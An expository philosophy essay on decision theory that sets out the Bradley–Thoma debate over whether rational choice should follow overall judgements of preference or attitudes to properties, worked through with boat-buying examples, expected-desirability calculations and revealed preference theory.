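# Do choices follow overall judgements or underlying attitudes to outcomes?

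## What is the difference between judging an option best and caring about its properties?

Decision theory starts from a ranking of alternatives, called the agent's preferences. Economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about what this ranking is. It might be a pattern in what the agent would choose, a set of verdicts she has reached, or something that follows from what she cares about, even where she has reached no verdict. The philosophers Richard Bradley and Johanna Thoma have argued over this in print. Their dispute matters most when a person's verdict about an option does not fit her attitudes to the option's features.

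Thoma (2019), in *Judgementalism about normative decision theory*, uses the example of someone buying a boat. The buyer finds it hard to compare the boats as wholes, but she knows what matters to her: price, longevity, performance and looks. She also has some idea of what affects these, such as the condition of the wood and the sail. She can use these features to form an overall judgement of each boat before buying one, or she can buy one without ever forming such a judgement.

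A *prospect* is a possible state of affairs that an agent can evaluate, such as owning one particular boat. Formally, it is a proposition, true in some possible circumstances and false in others. A *property* is a feature that prospects can share, such as being cheap or being made of mahogany. An agent has an *attitude to a property* when she counts it for or against whatever has it, leaving other features aside. Thoma's buyer likes the look of mahogany, so she counts it in favour of any boat made of it. She may still find the prospect of owning a mahogany boat undesirable, because she expects any such boat to either bankrupt her or leak. An *overall judgement* is an agent's verdict, all things considered, that one prospect is more desirable than another.

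The meaning of *preference* is disputed, so for now we can define it only minimally, as the ranking of prospects used in decision theory.

### Expected desirability and the Choice Principle

In the 2015 draft of *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (published in 2017), Bradley describes a decision problem by its options, states and outcomes. Options are actions the agent can perform or forgo. States are features of the world that she does not control but that determine what her action leads to. An outcome is what she ends up with if she takes a given option in a given state.

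One of his examples is a person with an appointment. If she walks she will arrive a little late. If she takes the bus she will arrive early in light traffic and very late in heavy traffic. Suppose that she thinks heavy and light traffic equally likely. Suppose also that the desirability of the bus ride is −2 in heavy traffic and 1 in light traffic, while walking has a desirability of −1 either way. The *expected desirability* of an option is the average of the desirabilities of its outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the probability of the state that leads to it:

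- Bus: (0.5 × −2) + (0.5 × 1) = −0.5
- Walk: (0.5 × −1) + (0.5 × −1) = −1

She should take the bus. With these numbers, the bus is the better option until the probability of heavy traffic reaches two thirds. The boat buyer might be uncertain whether a hull is sound, and the calculation would have the same form.

"Desirable" here means desirable in the agent's own estimation, which is different from being good for her. Bradley gives the example of lending money to an unreliable friend. Someone can think this the best thing to do, all things considered, while correctly believing that it is against her interests.

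The numbers usually come from comparisons that the agent makes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who ranks three holiday destinations, with Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and she finds Bangkok exactly as desirable as a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is at 0.75. The endpoints are arbitrary, so a scale from 1 to 5 would work just as well, with Bangkok at 4. This approach starts with the ranking and uses numbers to represent it, so anything unclear about the ranking is also unclear about the numbers.

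Bradley divides the advice to maximise expected desirability into two claims. The first, which he calls the Rationality Hypothesis, is that a rational agent prefers one prospect to another just when its expected benefit is greater, given her own degrees of belief and desire. This requires consistency but leaves the buyer free to care a great deal about looks or not at all. Because the hypothesis concerns only preferences, a second claim is needed to connect them with action. This claim, the Choice Principle, is that an agent should choose an option that she most prefers among those available.

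### Three readings of "preference"

The Choice Principle sounds close to a truism, but what it requires depends on what a preference is.

Many economists define preference by choice. Leonard Savage, whose work in the 1950s shaped modern decision theory, took a preference for one act over another to mean that a person would choose the first if she had to decide between them. Bradley thinks the most careful version of this idea treats a preference as a disposition to choose, which he compares to solubility. A soluble substance will not dissolve if the water has frozen, and a buyer disposed to choose one boat may take another when confused or angry. A ranking that an observer infers from an agent's choices is a *revealed preference*, which on this version is fallible evidence of the disposition.

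The main attraction of the dispositional reading is that it needs almost no psychology. Bradley notes that researchers have applied decision theory fruitfully to animals, plants, machines and groups by reading preference in this way. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023) argues that defining preference by choice links the two too closely. An agent may choose one thing while preferring another because she falsely believes that the other is not available. A player in a game also has preferences among outcomes that only her opponent can choose between. These objections are strongest against the view that preferences are just actual choices, because a person can have a disposition without having an occasion to act on it, as Bradley says of the preference that one's grandchildren have happy lives.

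Hausman's own view is a form of the judgement reading. He takes a preference to be an overall judgement, a "total subjective comparative evaluation". In everyday speech, preferences can be partial. A buyer can say that she prefers the mahogany boat but is taking the plain one because of the price, which her "preference" leaves out even though it bears on her choice. If preferences are to determine choices, given the agent's beliefs and available options, they must already take in price, looks, moral commitments and everything else the agent regards as relevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgements that explain choices and dispositions to choose, and are therefore distinct from both.

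In the draft, Bradley holds that a preference for one option over another requires both an overall judgement that the first is better and a disposition to choose it. The judgement explains why preferences can be criticised for inconsistency, and the disposition connects them to action. Thoma sets the disposition aside as an unnecessary restriction, because the Choice Principle already connects preference with choice for rational agents. She argues against *judgementalism*, the view that preferences are overall judgements, are prior to numerical utilities, and are the only attitudes that directly constrain rational choice. In his reply, *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, Bradley (2022) accepts the first two claims and denies ever having made the third.

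Thoma instead starts from the agent's *subjective reasons*, which are considerations that count for or against an option given the agent's own beliefs and attitudes. The buyer's subjective reasons concern the price, longevity, performance and looks of the boats in front of her. Together, these reasons make some boats more desirable than others from her point of view, and Thoma calls this *subjective desirability*. Thoma takes a preference to be a ranking by subjective desirability. The buyer's preference matches the verdict she would reach if she deliberated well from the reasons she has, and she can have it before she has deliberated at all.

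On Thoma's view, a ranking of prospects can exist before the agent works it out, much as a column of figures has a total before anyone adds it up. But addition has agreed rules, whereas Thoma concedes that philosophers have said little about how attitudes to properties combine into the desirability of a whole prospect. She also allows that an agent's reasons may leave it indeterminate which of two prospects is better, for instance when the underlying attitudes are vague, and in that case her reading yields no definite preference either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) also allows for undiscovered rankings. It says that when gaps in a person's preferences come only from a lack of knowledge or reflection, she may have a complete ranking that she could find by introspection or inference.

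### Where the readings agree and where they separate

Suppose the buyer has narrowed her search to a sloop and a ketch. The sloop is cheap, durable, quick and handsome, while the ketch is expensive, rotten, slow and ugly. She knows all this, and nothing else about the two boats matters to her.

In the ordinary case, she judges the sloop better, would choose it if offered both, and has reasons that support it. She then has the same preference on all three readings, and the Choice Principle recommends the same choice under each. Most choices are presumably roughly like this, which may be why decision theorists have been able to do so much work without settling what "preference" means.

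Now suppose she somehow comes to judge the ketch better. Or suppose she has not compared the two boats, and none of her other preferences commits her either way.

| Reading of "preference" | She judges the sloop better | She judges the ketch better | She has made no judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to choose | Sloop, if she tends to act on her judgement | Ketch, if she tends to act on her judgement | Whichever boat she would take if she had to choose |
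| Overall judgement | Sloop | Ketch | No preference between them |
| Ranking that her reasons support | Sloop | Sloop | Sloop |

In the middle case, the buyer's mistake is that her verdict does not fit her own attitudes. She has no false beliefs about the boats. Bradley mentions a person who takes vinegar for wine and drinks it, a choice that turns out badly but made sense given what the person believed. The buyer would be in a similar position if a lying broker had told her that the ketch was sound. Thoma holds that she should buy the sloop despite her verdict, while on the judgement reading the Choice Principle by itself directs her to buy the ketch.

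The case in which the buyer makes no judgement is less strange and probably much more common. On the dispositional reading, she still prefers one of the boats, provided that she would have to take one and that whichever she took would count as the one she prefers. On the judgement reading, she has no preference between them, so the Choice Principle has no preference to apply to. Thoma finds this hard to accept, since everything the buyer cares about favours the sloop and she would only need to think for a moment to see it.

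Thoma acknowledges that she did not choose the example for its realism. Every relevant property favours the sloop, so nobody has to ask how much speed is worth in money, and it is easy to agree that the buyer has more reason to choose it. The example shows that attitudes to properties can support a ranking the agent has not drawn up. It is less helpful for an ordinary choice between a cheaper boat and a faster one, where there is a stronger case for doubting that the buyer's attitudes settle the ranking before she has made up her mind.

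### What choice should answer to and what produces it

In the draft, Bradley states the Choice Principle as the claim that an agent "should/will" select the option she most prefers. The "should" version belongs to normative decision theory, which is about how agents ought to choose, and the "will" version belongs to descriptive decision theory, which is about explaining the choices they make. The disagreement about the sloop and the ketch is normative, because it concerns whether the buyer's choice should follow her overall judgement or the attitudes behind it. What led her to buy the boat she bought is a descriptive question, and the answer might be neither.

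She might have bought the sloop out of habit, because she has always sailed sloops. Her reasons would then support the purchase but would have played no part in it. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that some choices are habitual, some come from impulse or a sense of obligation, and others follow long deliberation. Thoma takes it to be uncontroversial among psychologists that people choose differently in different circumstances. What the buyer tells the broker is a *stated evaluation*, which is what an agent says it values, prefers or judges best. It may or may not report what produced the choice.

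Observing choices is often not enough to settle the descriptive question. Bradley imagines an animal that prefers green food to red, in a place where the green plants happen to be the edible ones. An observer could explain its diet by a preference for edible food. That explanation would fit the animal's choices but get their cause wrong, since the animal is choosing by colour. To tell the two explanations apart, the observer would need to see the animal choose where colour and edibility don't go together, or learn something about how it decides.

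Bradley and Thoma both let the meaning of "preference" vary with the question. Bradley treats preferences as judgements only when the agent is deliberating, because she is then trying to find out which boat is better, not to describe her own state of mind. When an observer is modelling someone else's decisions, he thinks it is better to speak of degrees of belief and desire, which need not come from conscious judgement. When the task is to explain behaviour, Thoma defends the economists' practice of treating preferences as redescriptions of choice. She argues that decision theory needs preferences over very finely described outcomes, such as drinking coffee on a morning when one is not running late and there is enough left for one's flatmate, and that people who choose without much reflection plausibly have no attitudes so detailed. Her proposal that preferences track subjective desirability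 applies only to normative theory, so it competes with Bradley's account of the deliberating agent and leaves open how any particular choice came about.

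## Why think that only overall judgements bind rational choice?

Judgementalism, as Thoma describes it, combines three claims: preferences are overall judgements, they are more basic than numerical utilities, and they alone directly constrain rational choice. Only the third claim rules out a direct role for the boat buyer's views on price, speed and looks. Bradley rejects that claim, but Thoma attributes it to him partly because the Choice Principle is his only requirement on the choices of an agent with unlimited powers of reasoning. She also thinks that some of his arguments point towards it.

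### What a deliberating agent is trying to find out

The case for treating preferences as judgements starts from the buyer's aim in deliberating, which is to find out which boat is better, not what she desires. In the draft of his book, Bradley contrasts this picture with Ethical Subjectivism, the view that a statement about desirability only expresses the speaker's tastes. If the buyer's preferences determined an outcome's value, he says, she could hardly be uncertain how much to value it. Yet people do wonder whether they have been giving speed too much weight. Bradley wants decision theory to leave room for objective values, without insisting that they exist, so that a person can have consistent preferences and still be mistaken about what is worth having.

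This is a good reason to think that deliberation ends in a judgement about the options, but it does not show that nothing else goes into deliberation. A buyer who looks at the boats and not at herself sees rotten planks and price tags, and she needs some attitude to these before she can judge the boats overall.

### Why comparisons come before numbers

Bradley calls the view that comparisons have priority over numbers "pragmatism". Part of the view is that we learn how strongly people desire things from how they compare them. The alternative is to look inward for a feeling of the right strength, and Bradley cites the philosopher Frank Ramsey's doubts about this. Ramsey observed that our strongest beliefs often come with hardly any feeling, because we take them for granted.

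The other part concerns explanation. Someone who prefers the sloop to the ketch and the ketch to a dinghy should prefer the sloop to the dinghy. Preferences that fit together in this way are *transitive*. A *representation theorem* is a proof that if a ranking meets certain conditions, including transitivity, then numbers of a certain kind can represent it. Bradley thinks that the conditions on rankings are easier to recognise as rational than the properties of the numbers, so the explanation should start from the conditions.

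Thoma reports two further reasons from the published book. First, people can seldom make precise numerical evaluations, and rationality does not require them to. Second, a theory based on comparisons is more general. A complete and consistent set of comparisons generates precise numbers, but someone who has compared only two of the nine boats for sale still has a preference between those two.

Not every comparison comes more easily than a number, though. In his reply, while answering a different critic, Bradley discusses comparisons made under two different suppositions. He measures the desirability of B on the supposition that A is true as

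V(B | A) = V(A and B) − V(A),

which is how much B adds if A is the case. Suppose the buyer wants to know whether a new sail would improve the sloop more than a new engine would improve the ketch. If the sloop is at 5 and would be at 8 with the sail, while the ketch is at 2 and would be at 4 with the engine, the sail adds 3 and the engine adds 2. But if the sloop is at 7, the sail adds only 1, even though the order of the four prospects is the same as before. Bradley thinks that people can make such comparisons, but only if they already have at least rough numbers, so he does not use them as a foundation for the numbers.

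The priority of comparisons also gives weaker support than it may seem to for the claim that only preferences bind choice. If utilities come from preferences, they cannot constrain choice independently of them. But this argument does not rule out that the buyer's dislike of rotten wood constrains her choice, since nobody derives that dislike from her ranking of boats.

### Internalism and the limits of what rationality requires

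The main support for the claim that only preferences bind choice is *internalism about rationality*, the view that what rationality requires of an agent depends only on her mental states. If two buyers have the same beliefs, desires and judgements, rationality requires the same of both, even if a broker has lied to one of them.

Bradley separates the requirement that attitudes be consistent with one another from the requirement that they respond well to the world, and counts only the first as a requirement of rationality. Someone who plans to take public transport to work is not irrational if she doesn't know it has stopped running. But if she knows and goes to the stop anyway, she is failing to do what seems best to her.

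He applies the same view to Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit calls this man's preferences irrational. Bradley thinks they are odd and perhaps mistaken, but that the man is inconsistent only if he accepts that pains on Tuesday should count as much as pains on Wednesday. Bradley calls this position "moderate Humeanism", a name he takes from the philosopher John Broome.

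If rationality requires only consistency with judgements the agent has already made, then only her judgements can constrain her choices. Preferences are the judgements of desirability that decision theory works with, but to conclude that only preferences bind choice, we must also assume that all of her judgements of desirability are about whole prospects.

Bradley does not hold that assumption consistently. In the draft he imagines a hedonist who considers cassoulet on a cool evening the greatest of pleasures. A critic might say that the hedonist has overlooked grilled sea bass on a warm evening by the sea, because of cultural bias or too little experimentation. Bradley describes this as a complaint about poor judgement, or about applying one's own values badly, rather than a charge of inconsistency. In the reply he is stricter, at least about attitudes to properties, and says that an agent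 whose overall ranking fails to reflect them has violated a requirement of rationality. The cases are not quite parallel, because the hedonist may never have tried the sea bass, while the boat buyer already has everything she needs to correct her mistake. But the stricter view lets attitudes to properties constrain preferences, which leaves Bradley and Thoma to argue about whether those attitudes also constrain choice directly.

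### Does "ought" imply "can"?

Bradley defends internalism by appealing to the principle that "ought implies can". Nobody could have known which lottery ticket would win, so nobody was required to choose it, even if it is natural to say after the draw "I should have chosen the other ticket". It seems we can ask people at most to go by the true odds. But Bradley points out that the true odds may be just as impossible to know when the decision has to be made. The best an agent can do at that moment is to act consistently on the judgements she has reached.

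Thoma objects that this argument proves too much. She considers a person who has intransitive preferences and sees nothing irrational in them. Our buyer might be such a person, preferring the sloop to the ketch, the ketch to the dinghy and the dinghy to the sloop. If a requirement lapses whenever an agent cannot work it out from her present beliefs and preferences, then the buyer is not required to change these preferences, and decision theory would apply only to people who already believed it.

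Bradley answers with a slightly different case, in which the person believes that rationality *requires* her preferences to be intransitive. He agrees that her preferences are irrational and that she ought to revise them, but he denies that this "ought" is one of rationality. His argument goes as follows:

- Consistency forbids her to adopt transitive preferences while she still believes that rationality requires intransitive ones.
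- Suppose that rationality also required her to adopt transitive preferences. Since its requirements do not contradict one another, it would then require her to give up the belief.
- On an internalist view, rationality does not require her to give up the belief, presumably because the belief is merely false.
- So the "ought" that tells her to adopt transitive preferences must have another source. Bradley suggests the practical advantages of being rational.

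Thoma would probably resist the point about the belief, because she holds that mistakes about what rationality requires do not excuse an agent, even if mistakes about morality or objective value do. Another problem with Bradley's answer is that he has to call the person's preferences irrational while denying that she is rationally required to correct them. He may accept this, since he thinks that such a person is not going wrong by her own standards. But it is then hard to see what calling her preferences irrational would mean, beyond that they fail a test she does not accept.

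Thoma thinks internalism is better based on the idea that rational requirements are meant to guide people. An agent who knows the requirements must be able to work out how to meet them by reasoning from her existing attitudes, without further information. This gives sensible results in both awkward cases. If someone explains transitivity to the buyer, she can find the cycle in her own preferences, but if a broker has lied to her about the hull, she can't discover the rot by reasoning from her beliefs. Broome has also argued that rationality is essentially connected with reasoning, and Bradley agrees that rational norms must guide action, though he thinks this fits well with "ought implies can".

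If this is the basis, requirements can depend on any attitude that an agent can reason from, including a liking for mahogany as well as overall judgements. Thoma also describes someone who decides whether to take an umbrella without considering whether it will rain, although she has beliefs about the weather and thinks it highly relevant. Her decision may fit her preferences among the options as she has described them and still be irrational. Bradley accepts that there is a requirement of rationality here and that the Choice Principle does not contain it. So internalism, which was supposed to show that only preferences bind choice, allows other attitudes to bind it too, and Thoma and Bradley agree on at least one case.

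### Must judgements be conscious?

The connection with reasoning creates a problem for the claim that preferences are judgements, because people can reason only from judgements they are aware of. According to Thoma, Bradley suggests at one point that judgements need not be conscious, but many of his arguments work only if they are. He distinguishes judgements from desires partly by saying that desires can guide behaviour without any conscious judgement. He also says that an agent's preferences are incomplete where she has not thought about the matter, which would not follow if she could have made the judgement unconsciously.

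If judgements are conscious, it is hard to say what utilities measure. The traveller's ranking, for example, put Bangkok at 0.75 on a scale from Amsterdam at 0 to Cardiff at 1. If 0.75 were how desirable Bangkok really is, her preferences would be judgements about a quantity that already existed, and they would no longer be more basic than the numbers.

Perhaps 0.75 is how desirable she *judges* Bangkok to be. This is easier to understand, but she may never have made that judgement. She compared Bangkok with the other cities and with a lottery, and Bradley's reason for starting with comparisons was that people can often make them when they cannot make numerical judgements. Or perhaps the number measures the strength of the judgement itself, but it is not clear what that strength would be. It cannot be confidence, because she may be equally sure of every comparison she has made.

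Thoma recommends that the judgementalist treat the numbers only as a convenient summary of the comparisons, which she says is the standard view among economists. Bradley does not want this, because he thinks desirabilities measure an attitude that comes in degrees. He could allow unconscious numerical judgements that are implicit in the conscious comparisons, but he would then need another way to distinguish judgements from desires and to explain how people reason from them. He does not address the problem in his reply. The summary view seems the least troublesome, although it changes the role of an expected desirability calculation. The −0.5 for the bus and the −1 for walking would summarise the traveller's preference for the bus and could not be her reason for it.

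### Hausman's "total" evaluations

Hausman's account of preferences as total comparative evaluations closely resembles Bradley's, and Bradley's draft draws on it, but Hausman aims to make sense of how economists explain choices.

The philosopher Erik Angner objected that the account commits economists to an implausible psychology, in which people weigh every relevant consideration before they prefer anything. Hausman agreed in 2023 that nobody could form a complete and transitive ranking of all alternatives. He replied that economists are idealising when they attribute such a ranking to people, and that they do not need a theory of how people could form one.

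He also clarified that a "total" ranking need not be carefully considered. It can rest on a whim or on ignorance of something important, and the person may abandon it as soon as they reflect on it.

If the buyer prefers the ketch on a whim and no other consideration moves her, she has a total evaluation in Hausman's sense, even though the phrase "all things considered" suggests that she has considered things. The idea that a rational choice must follow that evaluation and nothing else has little appeal, and Hausman does not propose it. He thinks that treating preferences as total evaluations is sensible for many of the purposes of explaining and predicting choices, but a very poor way to understand deliberation. Bradley wants preferences to be judgements in deliberation, where Hausman thinks the model is unsuitable.

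### Could preferences just be choices?

Economists who define preference by choice can avoid these questions about judgement. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, distinguishes three things called "revealed preference theory". The first is a research programme, begun by the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938, which developed ways to derive utility functions from data about choices. The second is the claim that choices are the only evidence economists should use. The third, which philosophers mostly argue about, is the claim that preferences in economics *are* patterns of choice.

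According to Beck, philosophers have relied on two main arguments against this claim. The first is that choices also depend on beliefs. In an example Beck takes from Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that he prefers wasabi would make bad predictions about his next meal. The second is that if preferring the vegetarian dish is the same thing as choosing it, the preference cannot explain the choice, because nothing causes itself.

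Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes to the argument from belief that the theorist should describe the options in a way that fits the agent's beliefs, but holds that the theorist can still treat the preference between them as a matter of behaviour. On this approach, Sam chose what he took to be avocado cream. Hausman thinks this concedes too much. He borrows a case from the philosopher Francesco Guala, in which Vincent goes to a pizzeria because he prefers it, while Tony goes to the same one because he wrongly believes his favourite is closed. If the description of what they chose includes their beliefs, Tony and Vincent made different choices, and nobody could tell this by watching them.

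Vredenburgh (2020) argues in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* that the objection about causes depends on a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject. On the alternative view, one can explain a choice by fitting it into a wider pattern.

Thoma adds that overall attitudes explain less than their defenders suppose. She imagines a child swapping picture cards with a friend. If an adult asked the child why she picked a certain card and she answered "because I preferred it", the adult would think she was joking. The adult wants to know what she likes about the card, perhaps that it completes a set or would be useful in a later game. Her attitude to some feature of the card makes the choice intelligible, and Thoma argues that an observer can infer such attitudes from a pattern of choices without also attributing an overall attitude.

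Thoma doubts that unreflective people have such overall attitudes at all. Thoma points to cases like that of someone who makes coffee while half asleep, thinking only of how good it will taste. If this person had an important meeting that day, she would make tea. Her choices are consistent, so an economist can model them, but she has never formed a view about drinking coffee on a morning without a meeting. Thoma cites some support from decision field theory, a psychological model in which a person's attention moves at random from one aspect of an option to another until her running evaluation reaches a threshold and she chooses, perhaps without ever having evaluated the option as a whole.

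Hausman replies that choices are no more finely described than attitudes are. Observers can see only that the woman drinks coffee on one day and tea on another, and an observer who has learned about her meetings will still be surprised when she drinks tea because of a sore throat. Whether describing choices or attitudes, the theorist idealises and adds detail where an application needs it. Hausman also asks what a revealed preference theorist should say about people who have never faced a certain choice. If preferences are actual choices, such people have no preference that the theory can identify. If preferences are what people *would* choose, the theorist is attributing a disposition that depends on what they believe is on offer, and Hausman regards such a disposition as a mental state.

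Hausman concedes that his account is less general, since he agrees with Guala that one can also attribute preferences to committees, animals and robots. Beck thinks that defenders of mental states can have this generality too. On a functionalist view, a preference is whatever state plays a certain causal role, however the agent is built. Beck also rejects the assumptions about that role on which Thoma bases her case against functionalism.

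Thoma defends the choice-based reading only for explaining behaviour, but her sleepy coffee drinker is also a problem for judgementalism about rational choice. If only overall judgements bind rational choice, and people often choose without forming one, then many ordinary choices are under hardly any rational constraint.

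## Can an attitude to a property be restated as a preference between prospects?

Thoma's case against judgementalism depends on the claim that a liking for mahogany is not a preference, because preferences are between prospects and mahogany is a property. But if liking mahogany is just preferring some prospects to others, the boat buyer's preferences already contain everything that constrains her choice. A decision theorist would then not have to add anything to the theory to agree with Thoma that the buyer ought to heed her taste in wood.

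The liking can't be restated as a preference for owning a mahogany boat over owning a pine one. To see why, we need a rule for the desirability of a prospect that could come true in more than one way.

### The value of owning a mahogany boat

The rule comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose version of decision theory Bradley extends. The traveller choosing between walking and the bus averaged over the outcomes of an action. Jeffrey applies the same kind of averaging to any proposition. Its desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, each weighted by its probability given that the proposition is true. If A could be true with S or without S, then

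V(A) = P(S | A) × V(A and S) + P(not-S | A) × V(A and not-S),

where V is desirability and P(S | A) is the probability of S given A. If A could be true in more ways, the sum has more terms.

Suppose that every boat for sale is either mahogany or pine and either sound or leaky, and that the buyer cares about nothing else. She values the four kinds of boat as follows:

| | Sound | Leaky | Share that leak |
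|---|---|---|---|
| Mahogany | 8 | −6 | 80% |
| Pine | 6 | −8 | 10% |
| Mahogany minus pine | 2 | 2 | |

A mahogany boat is worth 2 more to her than a pine boat in the same condition. But Jeffrey's rule gives:

- "I own a mahogany boat": (0.2 × 8) + (0.8 × −6) = −3.2
- "I own a pine boat": (0.9 × 6) + (0.1 × −8) = 4.6

She likes mahogany but prefers, by 7.8, to own a pine boat. Her taste in wood contributes 2 in favour of mahogany, and the risk of leaks contributes 9.8 against it, because a leak lowers a boat's value to her by 14 whichever wood it is made of, and mahogany boats are 70 percentage points more likely to leak. If both kinds leaked equally often, the two prospects would differ by exactly 2. Her preference between the general prospects is therefore a reliable guide to her attitude only when the wood isn't evidence about anything else she cares about. If she learned that fewer than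 about 24% of mahogany boats leak, with pine still at 10%, she would prefer to own a mahogany boat, although her taste in wood would not have changed.

Thoma makes the same point without numbers and adds that a view of a general prospect can't justify a view of a specific one. "I own a mahogany boat" is equivalent to a long list of alternatives, such as owning a mahogany boat that cost more than the deposit on a house, or owning one that did not. When the buyer inspects a leaky mahogany boat, she can't use her view of the general prospect as a reason for or against it, because her view of this boat is part of what determines that general view. The general prospect also includes mahogany boats that don't leak, which hardly matter here. It would be the same mistake in reverse to count the −3.2 against a boat she knows to be sound, because that would mark it down for other boats' leaks.

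In another of Thoma's cases, the buyer vaguely remembers that there may be ethical or environmental concerns about mahogany. She withholds judgement on owning a mahogany boat, but still counts the look of the wood in favour of any boat she is considering. She therefore has an attitude to the property without having a judgement of the general prospect.

### Comparing boats that differ only in their wood

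The liking may be better restated using the table. The buyer prefers a sound mahogany boat to a sound pine one, and a leaky mahogany boat to a leaky pine one. Perhaps her attitude to mahogany just is this pattern in her preferences between more specific prospects. Thoma reads the philosopher Philip Pettit as holding a view of this kind in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology* (1991), where attitudes to properties reduce to patterns in attitudes to prospects.

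Bradley replies to Thoma in a similar spirit. In his example, he wants a pear because he prefers sweet fruit and believes this pear is sweet. He says the sweetness of pears, or perhaps of fruit or edible things in general, explains his desire, rather than an "unattached" property of sweetness. A proposition can capture that sweetness as the set of possible worlds in which pears are sweet. If this pear is also discoloured, and he dislikes discoloured fruit, he may not want it. The relevant attitude is then the one he has to the intersection of the two propositions, the worlds in which pears are sweet and fruit is discoloured.

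Taking intersections does deal with the leaks, because no leaky boat contributes to the value of "I own a boat that is sound and mahogany", which is 8. But 8 is the value of the combination, and we can't tell from it how much is due to the wood. Narrowing the proposition further will not help. It would eventually describe one boat completely, and the buyer's attitude to it would be the judgement that her liking for mahogany was supposed to support. To isolate the wood's contribution, we have to compare two intersections that differ only in the wood.

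Bradley's measure of conditional desirability, V(B | A) = V(A and B) − V(A), is suited to this, although he defends it in answer to the philosopher James Joyce and does not apply it to Thoma's boats. Let A be "I own a sound boat". Its value depends on how common the two woods are among sound boats. Suppose that half of all the boats for sale are mahogany. Because most of those leak, only 2 in every 11 sound boats are mahogany, so owning a sound boat is worth (2/11 × 8) + (9/11 × 6), or about 6.36. Then:

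- V(mahogany | sound) = 8 − 6.36 = 1.64
- V(pine | sound) = 6 − 6.36 = −0.36

The difference is 2, as it should be. We subtracted the value of a sound boat from both figures, so it cancels out, and any other mix of boats would give the same answer. The calculation for leaky boats also gives 2.

Joyce prefers an absolute measure, on which the desirability of mahogany given a sound boat is the value of having both. That value is 8 for mahogany and 6 for pine. The difference is again 2, so a defender of the restatement does not need to choose between Bradley's measure and Joyce's.

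The buyer's ranking shows that she favours mahogany in both conditions, but we need numbers, at least rough ones, to show that the wood matters as much to her in a leaky boat as in a sound one. This is no obstacle for Bradley, who gets his numbers from preferences. If those preferences are detailed enough to cover matched pairs of boats, we can find the difference that mahogany makes by subtraction, and Thoma's argument doesn't require her to deny this. Thoma's mahogany example rules out inferring the buyer's liking for mahogany from the general prospect, but not from the matched pairs.

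### Liking mahogany or disliking pine

The difference of 2 still only compares the two woods. A buyer who likes mahogany and has no feelings about pine could value the four kinds of boat exactly as in the table, and so could a buyer who dislikes pine and has no feelings about mahogany. The difference therefore doesn't show whether a buyer counts mahogany in a boat's favour or pine against it.

Conditional desirability does not separate them, even though it gave mahogany a positive figure and pine a negative one, because those figures compare each wood with the sound boat that the buyer would expect to get. If 90% of the boats for sale were mahogany, two thirds of the sound ones would be, and owning a sound boat would be worth about 7.33. Mahogany would then add only 0.67, and pine would subtract 1.33. Only the gap between the two figures stays fixed when the market changes. Adding teak and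 oak to the comparison would show how mahogany ranks among more woods, but not the point at which the buyer starts to like a wood.

A similar problem arises for attempts to define wanting in terms of preference. Phillips-Brown (2021), in *What does decision theory have to do with wanting?*, criticises the idea that people want whatever they rank above the alternatives. Suppose a kidnapper tells you that two people will be shot unless you shoot one of them. You may prefer to shoot one, but you don't want to. A deeply depressed person may prefer some things to others while wanting nothing at all. People can also want something without ranking it above the alternatives. Someone about to draw a ticket from a hat can want the one worth 50 dollars and also want the one worth 100.

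Phillips-Brown proposes that a person wants whatever has an expected value above some threshold, and that the threshold varies with the purposes of the people describing her. We could similarly say that mahogany counts in a boat's favour if it makes the boat better than some standard, such as the same boat in painted plywood. But we could not tell from the buyer's preferences which standard to use. Phillips-Brown accepts the same kind of result for wanting, that what we can truly say someone wants depends partly on us.

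Fanciullo (2025), in *Preference as Desire*, would explain preference in terms of desire, rather than the reverse. On this view desire is the basic attitude, and to prefer one thing to another is to desire it more. If that is right, we should expect preferences to leave something out, since the difference in strength between two desires does not determine how strong either one is.

However, this loss may not matter for the question about choice. The buyer who loves mahogany and the buyer who hates pine assign the same value to every boat, so the difference between their attitudes gives neither a reason to choose differently from the other. They will choose alike from any selection and agree about when to buy nothing.

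### When mahogany looks tacky

The calculation so far assumes that mahogany always makes the same difference to a boat's value, but Thoma mentions that it might be tacky with some designs. Suppose the values in the table are for classic boats, and the buyer values a sound racing boat at 3 if it is mahogany and 5 if it is pine. Mahogany then adds 2 to the value of a classic boat and takes 2 from the value of a racing boat.

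Taking the average as her attitude to mahogany would be a mistake, because the average changes with the boats on the market. It would be 1 if three quarters of the boats were classic, and −1 if one quarter were. We found the same fault in the general prospect.

Thoma's own solution is to recognise further, more complex properties. For example, the buyer counts mahogany on a classic boat in its favour and mahogany on a racing boat against it. Thoma wants to avoid saying that the overall judgement supplies a reason that was missing from the considerations behind it, because she thinks such judgements only sum up the reasons an agent already has.

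But anyone who restates attitudes as preferences can do the same by holding the design fixed as well as the condition of the hull. V(mahogany | sound and racing) − V(pine | sound and racing) is −2, and the corresponding difference for classic boats is 2. So the tacky boats are a problem for anyone who assumes that the buyer has a single attitude to mahogany, whether or not they restate it as a preference.

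If the effect of the wood also depended on the paint, the rigging, the price and everything else, each complex property would have to describe an entire boat. There would then be no separate attitude to a property left to restate as a preference. This would also be a problem for Thoma, because her buyer would have no partial assessments from which to reach an overall one. Most tastes are presumably more stable than this, since otherwise people could not apply what they learned about their likings from one boat to the next. Models that build rankings from properties, such as those of Dietrich and List, have to either allow for such interactions or rule them out.

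### Which explains which?

Even if the buyer's liking matches her preferences perfectly, she might have the preferences because she has the liking. In her work on folk psychology, Thoma assumes that attitudes to general features at least partly explain attitudes to detailed outcomes. For example, Thoma might prefer coffee from her rainbow streetcar mug to tea from a plain grey one because she prefers coffee to tea and the streetcar mug to the grey one. If a liking for mahogany *causes* the buyer to prefer the mahogany boat in each pair, the liking cannot consist in those preferences, since nothing causes itself.

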